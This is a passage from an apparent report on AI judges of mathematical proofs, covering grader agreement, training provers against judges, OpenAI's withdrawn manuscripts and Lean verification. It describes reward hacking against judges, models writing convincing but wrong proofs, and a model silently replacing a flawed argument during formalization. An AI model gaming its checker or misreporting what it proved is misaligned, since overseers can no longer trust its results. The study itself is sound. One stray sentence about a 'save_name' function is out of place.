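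where $O_{ij}$ is the share of solutions that get grade $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because of the square, one disagreement of five points counts as much as 25 disagreements of one point.

Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76, and their grades differed by at most one point on 85 percent of the solutions. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts that well. The table gives averages over repeated single gradings, first with the marking scheme and a correct solution, and then without them. "Excess points" is how much higher the model's grades were than the experts'.

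| Model | Agreement with scheme | Excess points with scheme | Agreement without scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (thinking) | 0.63 | −0.6 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 0.61 | +0.3 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.1 | 0.04 |

Even when the researchers combined 16 gradings, no model's agreement reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. Without the marking scheme, the highest agreement was 0.53. The set has only six different problems, and the study did not include GPT-6 or other leading models of late 2026.

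### Errors that escaped notice

Ospanov and colleagues examined several cases in which a model's grade was far from the experts'. In one solution to a problem about sharing cupcakes, the student links people to single cupcakes instead of groups of neighbouring ones, then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition under which everyone can receive something different. The theorem is correct but useless here because the links are wrong, and the experts gave the solution 0.

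Gemini 3 Pro deducted points for the wrong definition but gave full marks for the two later parts, which both depended on that definition. Its most common grade was 6 out of 7. It graded each part separately and added up the points, a form of averaging that doesn't work for proofs.

A marking scheme can make this mistake more likely. Kimi K2.5 graded another solution to the cupcake problem that deserved 0. Without the scheme, it listed six major problems and gave an average of 0.69 points, but with the scheme it gave 7 points in all 16 attempts. The scheme lists what a correct proof contains, such as a graph, Hall's theorem and a reduction to a smaller case, and the flawed solution contained all of these in some form. The researchers saw this effect mainly in smaller models, and they chose the cases with the largest differences, so such extreme errors are not typical.

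In another solution, an index was off by one. Gemini 3 Pro gave the solution full marks in all 16 gradings, and in one of them it called the mistake "a minor typographical error". The experts gave 5 points because the next step of the proof no longer followed.

Some proofs contain errors in what they assume. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions. Each relied on at least one important claim that it did not justify. One proof introduced a false statement as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it. A search for such phrases, followed by a check with another model, found the problem in only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had usually applied a real result in a setting where it does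 not hold, without using such phrases.

### What training and repeated grading gained

Ospanov and colleagues also used deliberate errors to train judges. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 flawed solutions, then criticised and revised them until the errors fitted the target grades. The judges could then learn from labelled wrong examples, which in theory can reveal what correct examples alone cannot.

Training on most of these solutions raised the agreement of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had a marking scheme. Its grades went from 3.2 points too high on average to 0.3 points too high. When the training data left out the USAMO 2025 problems, agreement on those problems still rose to 0.23. On ProofBench, a separate collection of model-written proofs, agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Without a marking scheme the gains were small, and a larger model hardly improved on ProofBench.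 Much of the benefit seems to have come from stricter grading.

Repeated grading helped little because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same grade all 16 times for 38 of the 48 solutions, and taking its most common grade for each solution raised its agreement with the experts only from 0.449 to 0.454.

The researchers had more success when they made the model write the best defence it could of each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how well each defence fit the solution. An algorithm assigned more of the 16 ratings to the most promising grades and chose the lower grade in a tie. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement to 0.625 and cut its excess from 1.4 points to 0.3. For Qwen3.5-27B, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.57. Rating every defence five times gave 0.56, so most of the gain came from the defences, and the algorithm mainly reduced the number of ratings. The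 method needs a marking scheme and a correct solution, which don't exist for new research.

### Errors that models make on their own

Deliberate errors may differ from the ones models make when trying to prove something. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end, since an early slip is often harmless and a later error fatal. The table shows how four models judged these proofs. The last column counts a wrong proof only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

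| Judge | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62 percent of the wrong proofs and GPT-5.5 accepted 27 percent. About two-thirds of the wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, and most of the others were incomplete or structurally flawed. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 correct proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as an error. The researchers had kept proofs on which repeated automatic checks disagreed, so judges would probably do better on a random sample.

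Models that write better proofs also tend to be better at rejecting wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models and 31 problems. But a model is not necessarily better at judging its own proofs than another model's. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to find the first error in proofs written in a simple formal style. OpenAI's o3 was right on 92 percent of the proofs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, but on only 81 percent of its own.

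Errors in full research papers are even harder to detect. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two judging methods on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs, both methods missed about 40 percent of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the corrections, although some of these may have been real errors the authors had not noticed.

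Identifying wrong proofs usually takes an expert, but a computer can do it when the proofs are in a formal language such as Lean. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) makes minimal changes to valid Lean proofs, uses Lean to confirm that the changed proofs fail, and tests whether learned judges can tell the valid proof from the changed one in each pair.

### Choosing among many attempts

False acceptance becomes more likely when a judge chooses among many attempts at one problem. Suppose a judge passes 10 percent of wrong proofs, and a model makes 16 independent attempts that are all wrong. The judge rejects every one with probability $0.9^{16}$, or about 0.19, so the chance that at least one passes is

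$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81.$$

The next table gives this probability for other judges and numbers of attempts.

| Wrong proofs the judge passes | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 27% | 27% | 99% | almost 100% |

To keep the risk under 5 percent with 16 attempts, the judge could pass at most 0.32 percent of wrong proofs.

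Real attempts are not independent. In their olympiad study, Petrov and colleagues found that models often tried the same wrong strategy every time. If all 16 attempts had the same error and the judge treated them alike, the risk would stay at 10 percent. The true risk is usually between 10 and 81 percent.

The share of accepted proofs that are wrong also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose the same judge accepts 80 percent of correct proofs:

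| Attempts that are correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 8% | 9% | 53% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 9.9% | 93% |

The judge is equally good in each row, but on the hardest problem nearly everything it accepts is wrong. Models that admit failure, as GPT-6 Astra did on BrokenArXiv, reduce this risk because fewer wrong proofs reach the judge. But *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often write "elegant-looking but incorrect proofs" when they fail to solve a problem.

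### Training a model against a judge

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the model that writes the proofs. The model writes many proofs, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds that scored well. Repeating the selection round after round favors near misses because they are the wrong proofs most likely to pass.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. At the start, 1 percent of a model's proofs are correct, 9 percent are near misses and 90 percent contain crude errors. After each round of training, the model produces the three kinds in the same proportions as among the proofs the judge accepted in the round before.

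| | Judge accepts | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 80% | 1% | 10% | 16% |
| Near misses | 60% | 9% | 67.5% | 83% |
| Crude errors | 2% | 90% | 22.5% | 1% |
| Wrong proofs that pass | | 7% | 46% | 59% |

The judge does not change, but the share of wrong proofs it passes rises from 7 to 59 percent because the model now makes different mistakes. Testing the judge on the original proofs would not reveal this increase.

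Training still helps in this example, since the share of correct proofs rises from 1 to 16 percent. The ratio of correct proofs to near misses grows by a factor of 80/60 each round, so correct proofs would be as common as near misses after about eight rounds. If the judge accepted near misses as often as correct proofs, there would always be nine near misses for every correct proof.

There is little direct evidence on how strong this effect is for proofs. In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues knew of no public work that had trained a model to write proofs against a learned judge. But models seem to adapt to whatever checks their work. Training on problems with a single final answer usually requires the model to put that answer in a box, where a program can read it. Petrov and colleagues found that models often boxed an answer in olympiad proofs too, even when the problem did not call for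 one. On a problem where the answer was "all even numbers", QwQ found the correct answer and then boxed only the number 2.

Judges can also learn to grade a proof's appearance instead of its correctness. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a judge on about 3,000 proofs with human verdicts. Its precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, rose from 23 to 54 percent on a set of competition proofs. They then tested it on solutions to problems with known answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model so that a model's style would not indicate whether its solution was right. On this test, precision rose only from 60 to 63 percent, within the margin of error. They suspect that the judge had mainly learned to recognise bad style, such as missing justifications. A model trained against this judge could raise its score by writing justifications that look complete.

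### Checking the judge

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that trains a proof writer and a judge together. The judge lists the problems it finds in a proof, and the writer earns more reward for finding and fixing such problems before submitting its proof. As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to judge. The developers therefore run the judge many more times on the difficult ones and use the results as new training labels, without human graders, so that the judge keeps learning from the writer's latest near misses.

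A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can reject a wrong proof for an invented reason and still be rewarded. DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a second check, called meta-verification, on whether the problems the judge reports are real, and reports that this greatly reduced invented problems. Meta-verification less obviously helps with false acceptance, since a judge that overlooks an error reports nothing for the second check to examine.

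Kong and colleagues avoided this gap by comparing their judge's explanations with expert-written analyses, which also list the errors the judge missed. They tested the resulting judges on 94 proofs held out of training. A judge rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3 percent of the wrong proofs, and one also rewarded for its explanations rejected 72.1 percent. More expert labels and extra correct examples raised this to 77.0 percent.

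The final system accepts a proof only if eight separate runs of the judge all accept it. Requiring all eight to agree raised the share of wrong proofs rejected to 85.0 percent and lowered the share of correct proofs accepted only slightly, from 81.4 to 79.4 percent. On the same proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0 percent of the wrong ones and accepted 63.2 percent of the correct ones.

Fifteen percent of the wrong proofs passed all eight runs. If the runs had made independent mistakes, each passing 23 percent of wrong proofs, fewer than one in 100,000 would have passed all eight. The runs mostly miss the same errors, so training labels that come from repeated runs of a judge will also miss many of them.

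## The wrong sign that undid three AI-written papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of unsolved problems in number theory, geometry, computer science and other fields. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

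### From one sign to three withdrawals

One of the three papers, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations, as $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ defines a circle, but usually in many more dimensions. According to the conjecture, certain features of such a shape, which mathematicians can detect with calculus, always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. The general conjecture is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The October release solved none of them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

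The error was a sign recorded as +1 that should have been −1. The argument needed a certain count to be zero, because only then did a classical theorem apply. A very simple sum shows how one sign can matter this much:

$$(+1) + (-1) = 0, \qquad\text{but}\qquad (-1) + (-1) = -2.$$

With the correct sign, the count was not zero, so the theorem did not apply and the argument failed. Two other papers used the same construction and failed for the same reason.

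A wrong sign in a paper is often harmless, for example when the next line uses the right one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, notes that models checking mathematics often fail to separate serious errors from trivial slips, partly because both may involve only one or two symbols. To tell them apart, a reader has to check which later steps use the wrong value.

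Correcting the sign does not repair the proof, because the argument worked only with the wrong sign. By contrast, one extra line made the vulnerable `save_name` function safe. Changing one symbol in the withdrawn paper gives a paper with the correct sign but no proof of the theorem. A valid proof may need an entirely different idea.

OpenAI withdrew the proofs, but the three claims could still be true, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. They have been neither proved nor disproved.

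### Other corrections and confirmations

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included an update to one outdated citation and, according to the announcement quoted by Retraction Watch, "proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies". The manuscripts with repaired proofs are better examples of near misses than the withdrawn ones, because their flawed proofs turned out to be close to valid ones.

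Some of the results also had formal proofs in Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 300 main results with formal proofs out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42 percent. The 719 excludes the three papers withdrawn from the original 722, so the figure doesn't show whether those three had formal proofs. They probably did not, because if Lean had accepted a proof of the same theorem, OpenAI could have kept the theorem and replaced the faulty written argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

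Later checks found more mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking system that runs on leading language models. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, though some of these preprints may not belong to the October release. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

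### Why the withdrawals do not give an error rate

Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 percent, were withdrawn. That figure counts only fatal errors that came to light within a day, so it does not measure how many manuscripts are wrong. All three withdrawals came from the same mistake, so they are not independent evidence of how often the model fails. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there would be more errors.

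OSVerify's eleven out of eleven also can't be used as an error rate for the release, because those preprints weren't a random sample and their main conclusions held up. To estimate the rate, experts would have to read a random sample of the manuscripts in full and separate fatal errors from repairable ones.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI arrived at the 372 groups by giving its model about 4,000 problems. The company claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the groups and special cases for another 27 percent. If the model had written a wrong proof for each of the other 3,600 or so problems, and OpenAI's checks had passed 1 percent of those proofs, about 36 false results would have entered the release.

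The real number could be far lower, since the model may have reported failure on most of those problems. Outsiders have little basis for an estimate because, as Leech and colleagues point out, OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

Human mathematicians have also accepted proofs with errors that are easy to miss. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

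Kempe used the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set this region aside, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and then put the region back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the region can have the fourth. Otherwise, he has to free one of the colours around it.

To do this, Kempe swapped two colours within a chain, a connected group of regions that have only those two colours. For example, he could start at a blue region, follow every path through blue and yellow regions, and turn the blue ones yellow and the yellow ones blue. A single swap is always safe because all the other regions that touch the chain are red or green.

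This method works when the region has four neighbours. With five neighbours, there are cases where no single swap is certain to free a colour, and Kempe made two. One exchanged blue and yellow in the chain that starts at neighbour 2, and the other exchanged blue and green in the chain that starts at neighbour 5:

| Neighbour, in order around the region | Before | After both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red |
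| 2 | blue | yellow |
| 3 | green | green |
| 4 | yellow | yellow |
| 5 | blue | green |

None of the neighbours is blue any more, so the region can be blue. Kempe correctly showed that each swap works on the original colouring, but he overlooked that the two can interfere. The first swap turns some yellow regions blue, and the second turns some green regions blue. If one of those yellow regions borders one of those green regions, two neighbouring regions end up blue. Heawood drew a map of 25 regions on which this happens.

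Each swap is valid on its own, so a reader who checks them separately will find nothing wrong. Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours in another way, so it refutes Kempe's method but not the theorem. Heawood also used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are always enough.

The theorem turned out to be true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts this in a history of how mathematicians accept proofs.

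Kempe's error went unnoticed for eleven years, while people found OpenAI's a day after publication. This is a poor comparison of human and AI reliability, because many people were examining OpenAI's release at once, and it may still contain errors that take longer to find.

### How much do human readers check?

Modern referees have missed errors too. Fukui describes how Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, discovered years after publication that an important lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Another of his papers, published in 1991, made a false claim. The errors survived because other mathematicians rarely check a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail. Fukui also cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed.

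Careful refereeing can work very well. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. But the proof was the most important result in decades, and some of the best possible readers checked it. Few of the 722 manuscripts are likely to get that much attention.

The objections in *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) centre on limited attention. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and using its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that, since a model can produce proofs at almost no cost, releasing them in bulk pressures mathematicians into working as unpaid checkers for a private company. They say that mathematicians have no duty to read these proofs,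 and that whoever announces a result has to show why it deserves attention.

DeMillo and Lipton suggest a practical test in which a developer chooses one theorem, submits an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and sends someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance proves little, but a company that repeatedly presented broken proofs would damage its reputation.

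They cite the withdrawals as evidence that automated proof production is fragile. OpenAI announced the withdrawals and attached a notice to each paper explaining the gap, so it did not withdraw them "quietly", as they say it was forced to do. Their point about how much work checking takes is stronger, since OpenAI published manuscripts at different stages of verification and left some of the checking to readers.

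DeMillo and Lipton also put the number of papers with Lean proofs at 162 instead of 300. The lower figure may refer to groups of problems, since 162 is 44 percent of 372.

They also argue that a proof nobody can read is almost useless even if correct, because mathematicians cannot learn a technique from it and apply it elsewhere. However, in *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups and extracted lemmas, constructions and methods of proof that might be reused. Xie leaves their validity for later study and calls the judgments of novelty provisional, but this is still some evidence that parts of the release are readable.

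The social process that DeMillo and Lipton defend eventually caught Kempe's mistake. But Voevodsky's case suggests that it works slowly even for well-known authors, and it would have to be much faster to keep up with releases of this size.

### AI checks of published papers

AI can also reduce the human attention needed to find errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in research areas of personal interest. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. Some of the flags were counterexamples to published theorems.

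One of the five was a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of one theorem described certain sets incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to hold. The other author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier, so the model had found a real error without being told where to look.

All five flags were correct, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If only 55 percent of such flags were correct, five independent ones would all be correct about 5 percent of the time, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that the result also doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed. In a comment on the post, Michael Rozynski warned that there may be many, because models learn from a literature that contains such mistakes.

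*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports a larger check, of theorems from one of the most respected mathematics journals. Researchers translated the main statements of 50 papers into a formal language and used two AI models to look for mistakes in the translations. In seven papers, the models found that the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, so specialists may have taken them for granted.

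Checking a reported error takes far less work than checking a whole paper. If a model reports that a lemma fails for $n = 2$ and gives the calculation, a mathematician can confirm the error in minutes. Castillo-Ramirez estimates that certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. The calculation demonstrates the error, much as an input that crashes a program demonstrates a security flaw, but a report of no errors comes with no similar demonstration.

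A proof can pass several AI reviews and still be wrong, as happened with an AI-assisted proof by Q. Tang. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed the error, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times without finding a mistake. OSVerify then found another error, which again invalidated the proof.

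Castillo-Ramirez proposes that journals run an AI check on each submission and have referees examine any specific objections it raises. This would direct referees' attention to where errors are most likely, but they would still have to read the parts the AI did not flag.

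## Formal proof checking, and whether the right statement was checked

A person or a program writes a formal proof in a language in which every symbol has a fixed meaning, and a computer checks every step. An incorrect proof fails this check however closely it resembles a correct one. But the computer only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written, so someone still has to judge whether that statement is the intended one.

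### How Lean checks a short proof

David Hilbert defined formal proof about a hundred years ago, as Nesterov (2026) recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A proof is a list of statements $A_1, \dots, A_n$ that ends with the theorem. Each statement $A_i$ must be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier statements, some $A_j$ and "$A_j$ implies $A_i$". Checking such a list takes no mathematical insight, because a program can compare the statements symbol by symbol.

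Writing formal proofs used to take years. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, AI systems began autoformalization, the automated writing of formal proofs, on a large scale. An Anthropic system formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

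In most programming languages, a type says what kind of data a program handles, such as whole numbers or text. Lean also uses types for statements. As LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains, a program whose type is a given statement is a proof of that statement. The encyclopedia entry *Lean (proof assistant)* has a short example, shown here with different names:

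```lean
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun ⟨x, y⟩ => ⟨y, x⟩
```

The first line states that, for any statements $p$ and $q$, "$p$ and $q$" implies "$q$ and $p$". The second line is the proof. It takes a proof of "$p$ and $q$", splits it into `x` (a proof of $p$) and `y` (a proof of $q$), and returns the two in the opposite order.

Changing one letter at the end gives the near miss `⟨x, x⟩`. Lean compares each part with what the statement requires:

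| Part of the result | Lean needs a proof of | Correct version | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $q$ | `y` proves $q$ | `x` proves $p$, so Lean rejects it |
| Second | $p$ | `x` proves $p$ | `x` proves $p$ |

Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a single invalid step is enough for it to reject a proof that otherwise matches the correct one.

However, the near miss `⟨x, x⟩` is a valid proof of a different statement. Lean would accept it if the statement ended in `p ∧ p` instead of `q ∧ p`.

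### What the verdict depends on

A small program called the kernel checks the complete proof against fixed rules, and Lean accepts the proof only if it passes. Other parts of Lean, or an AI system, can search for the proof by any method. A poor method may waste time, but it can't make a correctly working kernel accept an invalid step.

The kernel is also a program, so something has to check it too. DeMillo and Lipton consider this kind of regress one of the fatal weaknesses of automated proof. Kernels do have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, links to an August 2026 postmortem of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which can let a false theorem through. Running a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, because an invalid proof would pass only if both kernels had a fault that accepted the same invalid step.

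Mathematicians took this kind of extra care with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of it in November 2026. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a way to audit Lean proofs, cites a joint statement on the proof from the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library. It also cites an independent run of the proof through a kernel and a check of the theorem's statement.

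A Lean file can also contain gaps that its author has declared openly. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and an author can add new axioms, including one that asserts the theorem itself. The tool Comparator checks for both. Someone trustworthy states the theorem in one file, and the proof goes in another. According to a copy of the tool's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a successful check guarantees that the second file proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. The example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only three axioms, which the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual describes as known to be consistent.

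### Checking a few symbols at random

Lean reads the whole proof, but in theory a checker could read just a few bits. A theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs, which Sanjeev Arora, Madhu Sudan and others proved in 1992, shows how to rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test at random. Each test reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. If the original proof is valid, the rewritten one passes every test. If the statement is false, any supposed proof of it fails a random test with probability at least 1/2. Twenty independent tests therefore reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to less than one in a million.

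Parity shows how rewriting can magnify a small difference. We can replace a string of bits with a table that gives the parity of every group of its bits. For the strings 101 and 100, the tables are:

| Bits in the group | Parity for 101 | Parity for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0 | 0 |
| third | 1 | 0 |
| first and second | 1 | 1 |
| first and third | 0 | 1 |
| second and third | 1 | 0 |
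| all three | 0 | 1 |

The strings differ in one bit out of three, but the tables differ in four entries out of eight. Tables for any two different strings of the same length differ in exactly half their entries, so a randomly chosen entry reveals the difference half the time.

The checker must also check that the table is genuine, since a dishonest author could fill it with anything. It picks two groups of bits at random, adds their entries, and takes the remainder after dividing by 2. The result should equal the entry for the group of bits that are in exactly one of the two. A table that differs from every genuine one in many entries will often fail this test.

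The checker treats each step of the proof as an equation between bits and adds up a random selection of the equations. If even one equation is false, the sum is false half the time. One invalid step among 199 valid ones is therefore as easy to detect as a hundred invalid steps.

This simple scheme is impractical because its table for a 100-bit string has more than $10^{30}$ entries. The full theorem uses shorter codes, whose length grows only as a fixed power of the original proof's length.

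Even if 99 percent of the steps in an ordinary proof are valid, the theorem may be false. But if a rewritten proof passes 99 percent of the possible tests, the statement must be true, because no attempted proof of a false statement passes more than half of them.

Mathematicians don't check proofs this way because the rewriting starts from a complete formal proof, which Lean can already check step by step. Rewriting such a proof would take far more work than checking it, though checking can still require a powerful computer. Buzzard's ran out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed a machine with 96 processor cores. Cryptographers do use related methods, which let one computer check that another has carried out a long calculation correctly. Like the kernel, a random test can't show that the statement is the intended one.

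### True theorems that nobody meant

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this remaining danger specification risk, the risk that a formal statement differs from what the mathematician had in mind. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This seems to say that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The truth of the statement depends on small changes to its conditions:

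| Conditions on the whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ | Is $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ always true for $n \ge 3$? |
|---|---|
| all at least 0 | No, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ |
| all at least 0, and not all 0 | No, since $1^3 + 0^3 = 1^3$ |
| all at least 1 | Yes, this is Fermat's Last Theorem |
| all at least 1, and $c \le a$ | Yes, because $a^n + b^n > a^n \ge c^n$ |

The first two mistakes are easy to discover, because Lean will reject any attempted proof. The last is more dangerous, because Lean would accept its one-line proof and a reader could easily overlook the extra condition in a long file.

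A definition can change a theorem's meaning in a way that is hard to notice. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a textbook that defines $n$ as the least natural number for which $x_1 + x_2 = n$ has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets $r = 1/(n+1)$ and claims that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. But $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$ is always a solution, so neither $n$ nor $r$ exists.

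A translation of this text into Lean might use the standard function `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set here is empty, so $n$ is 0 and $r$ is 1, and Lean accepts the equation. The formal theorem is true, but the textbook's claim is about a number that does not exist.

### Why no program can always translate faithfully

In this example the missing number is easy to spot. Bastounis and colleagues proved that no program can spot it in every case. They replace $x_1 + x_2 - n$ with any polynomial $p$ that has whole-number coefficients and at least ten variables, and define $n$ as the least natural number for which

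$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers. No program can decide for every $p$ whether such an $n$ exists, even if it can consult a perfect tester for the halting problem.

The proof turns programs into polynomials. A classical theorem gives each program a polynomial for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input $n$. So the number $n$ in the definition exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. A halting tester could check the inputs one at a time and would eventually find such an input if there were one, but the search would never end if the program stopped on every input.

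Bastounis and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the number of nested limits needed to compute its answer. The halting problem needs one, and this problem needs two. Definitions that alternate more times between "for every" and "there is" can require arbitrarily many, which is why the researchers describe faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer and never be wrong. As with halting, it doesn't rule out a translator that handles nearly all real mathematics correctly and flags uncertain cases. A translator could also write the textbook's hidden assumption into the formal statement, as in "if such an $n$ exists, then $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$". Readers could then see that the statement leaves open whether $n$ exists.

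It can be unclear what counts as a "faithful" translation. If a printed theorem is false because it lacks an assumption, as with the seven from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a word-for-word translation is also false, but adding the assumption departs from the text. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, the auditing models had to look for errors that made a formal statement either wrong or unfaithful to the paper.

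### The Navier–Stokes theorem and its two proofs

A Lean proof can also establish exactly the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues tested this with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, a flawed proof that used the wrong factors, and asked for a Lean version of it:

$$\text{wrong: } (x-1)(x+1)^2, \qquad \text{right: } (x+1)(x-1)^2.$$

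At $x = 0$ the wrong product is $-1$, while the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factors, so anyone who took Lean's acceptance as showing that the original argument was correct would have accepted a wrong proof.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how the systems work. An AI system proposes a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the theorem ends the search, including one that repairs or abandons the written argument.

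They found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof, and Hales lists the result among the theorems that mathematicians have formalized. The theorem is therefore proved even if the written argument is wrong.

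The first mismatch is in an estimate that the written proof uses along the way. Write $N^{-1}F$ for the solution of a certain equation with input $F$, and $\|F\|_r$ for the largest size that $F$ or any of its first $r$ derivatives reaches. For each whole number $m$, the two versions are

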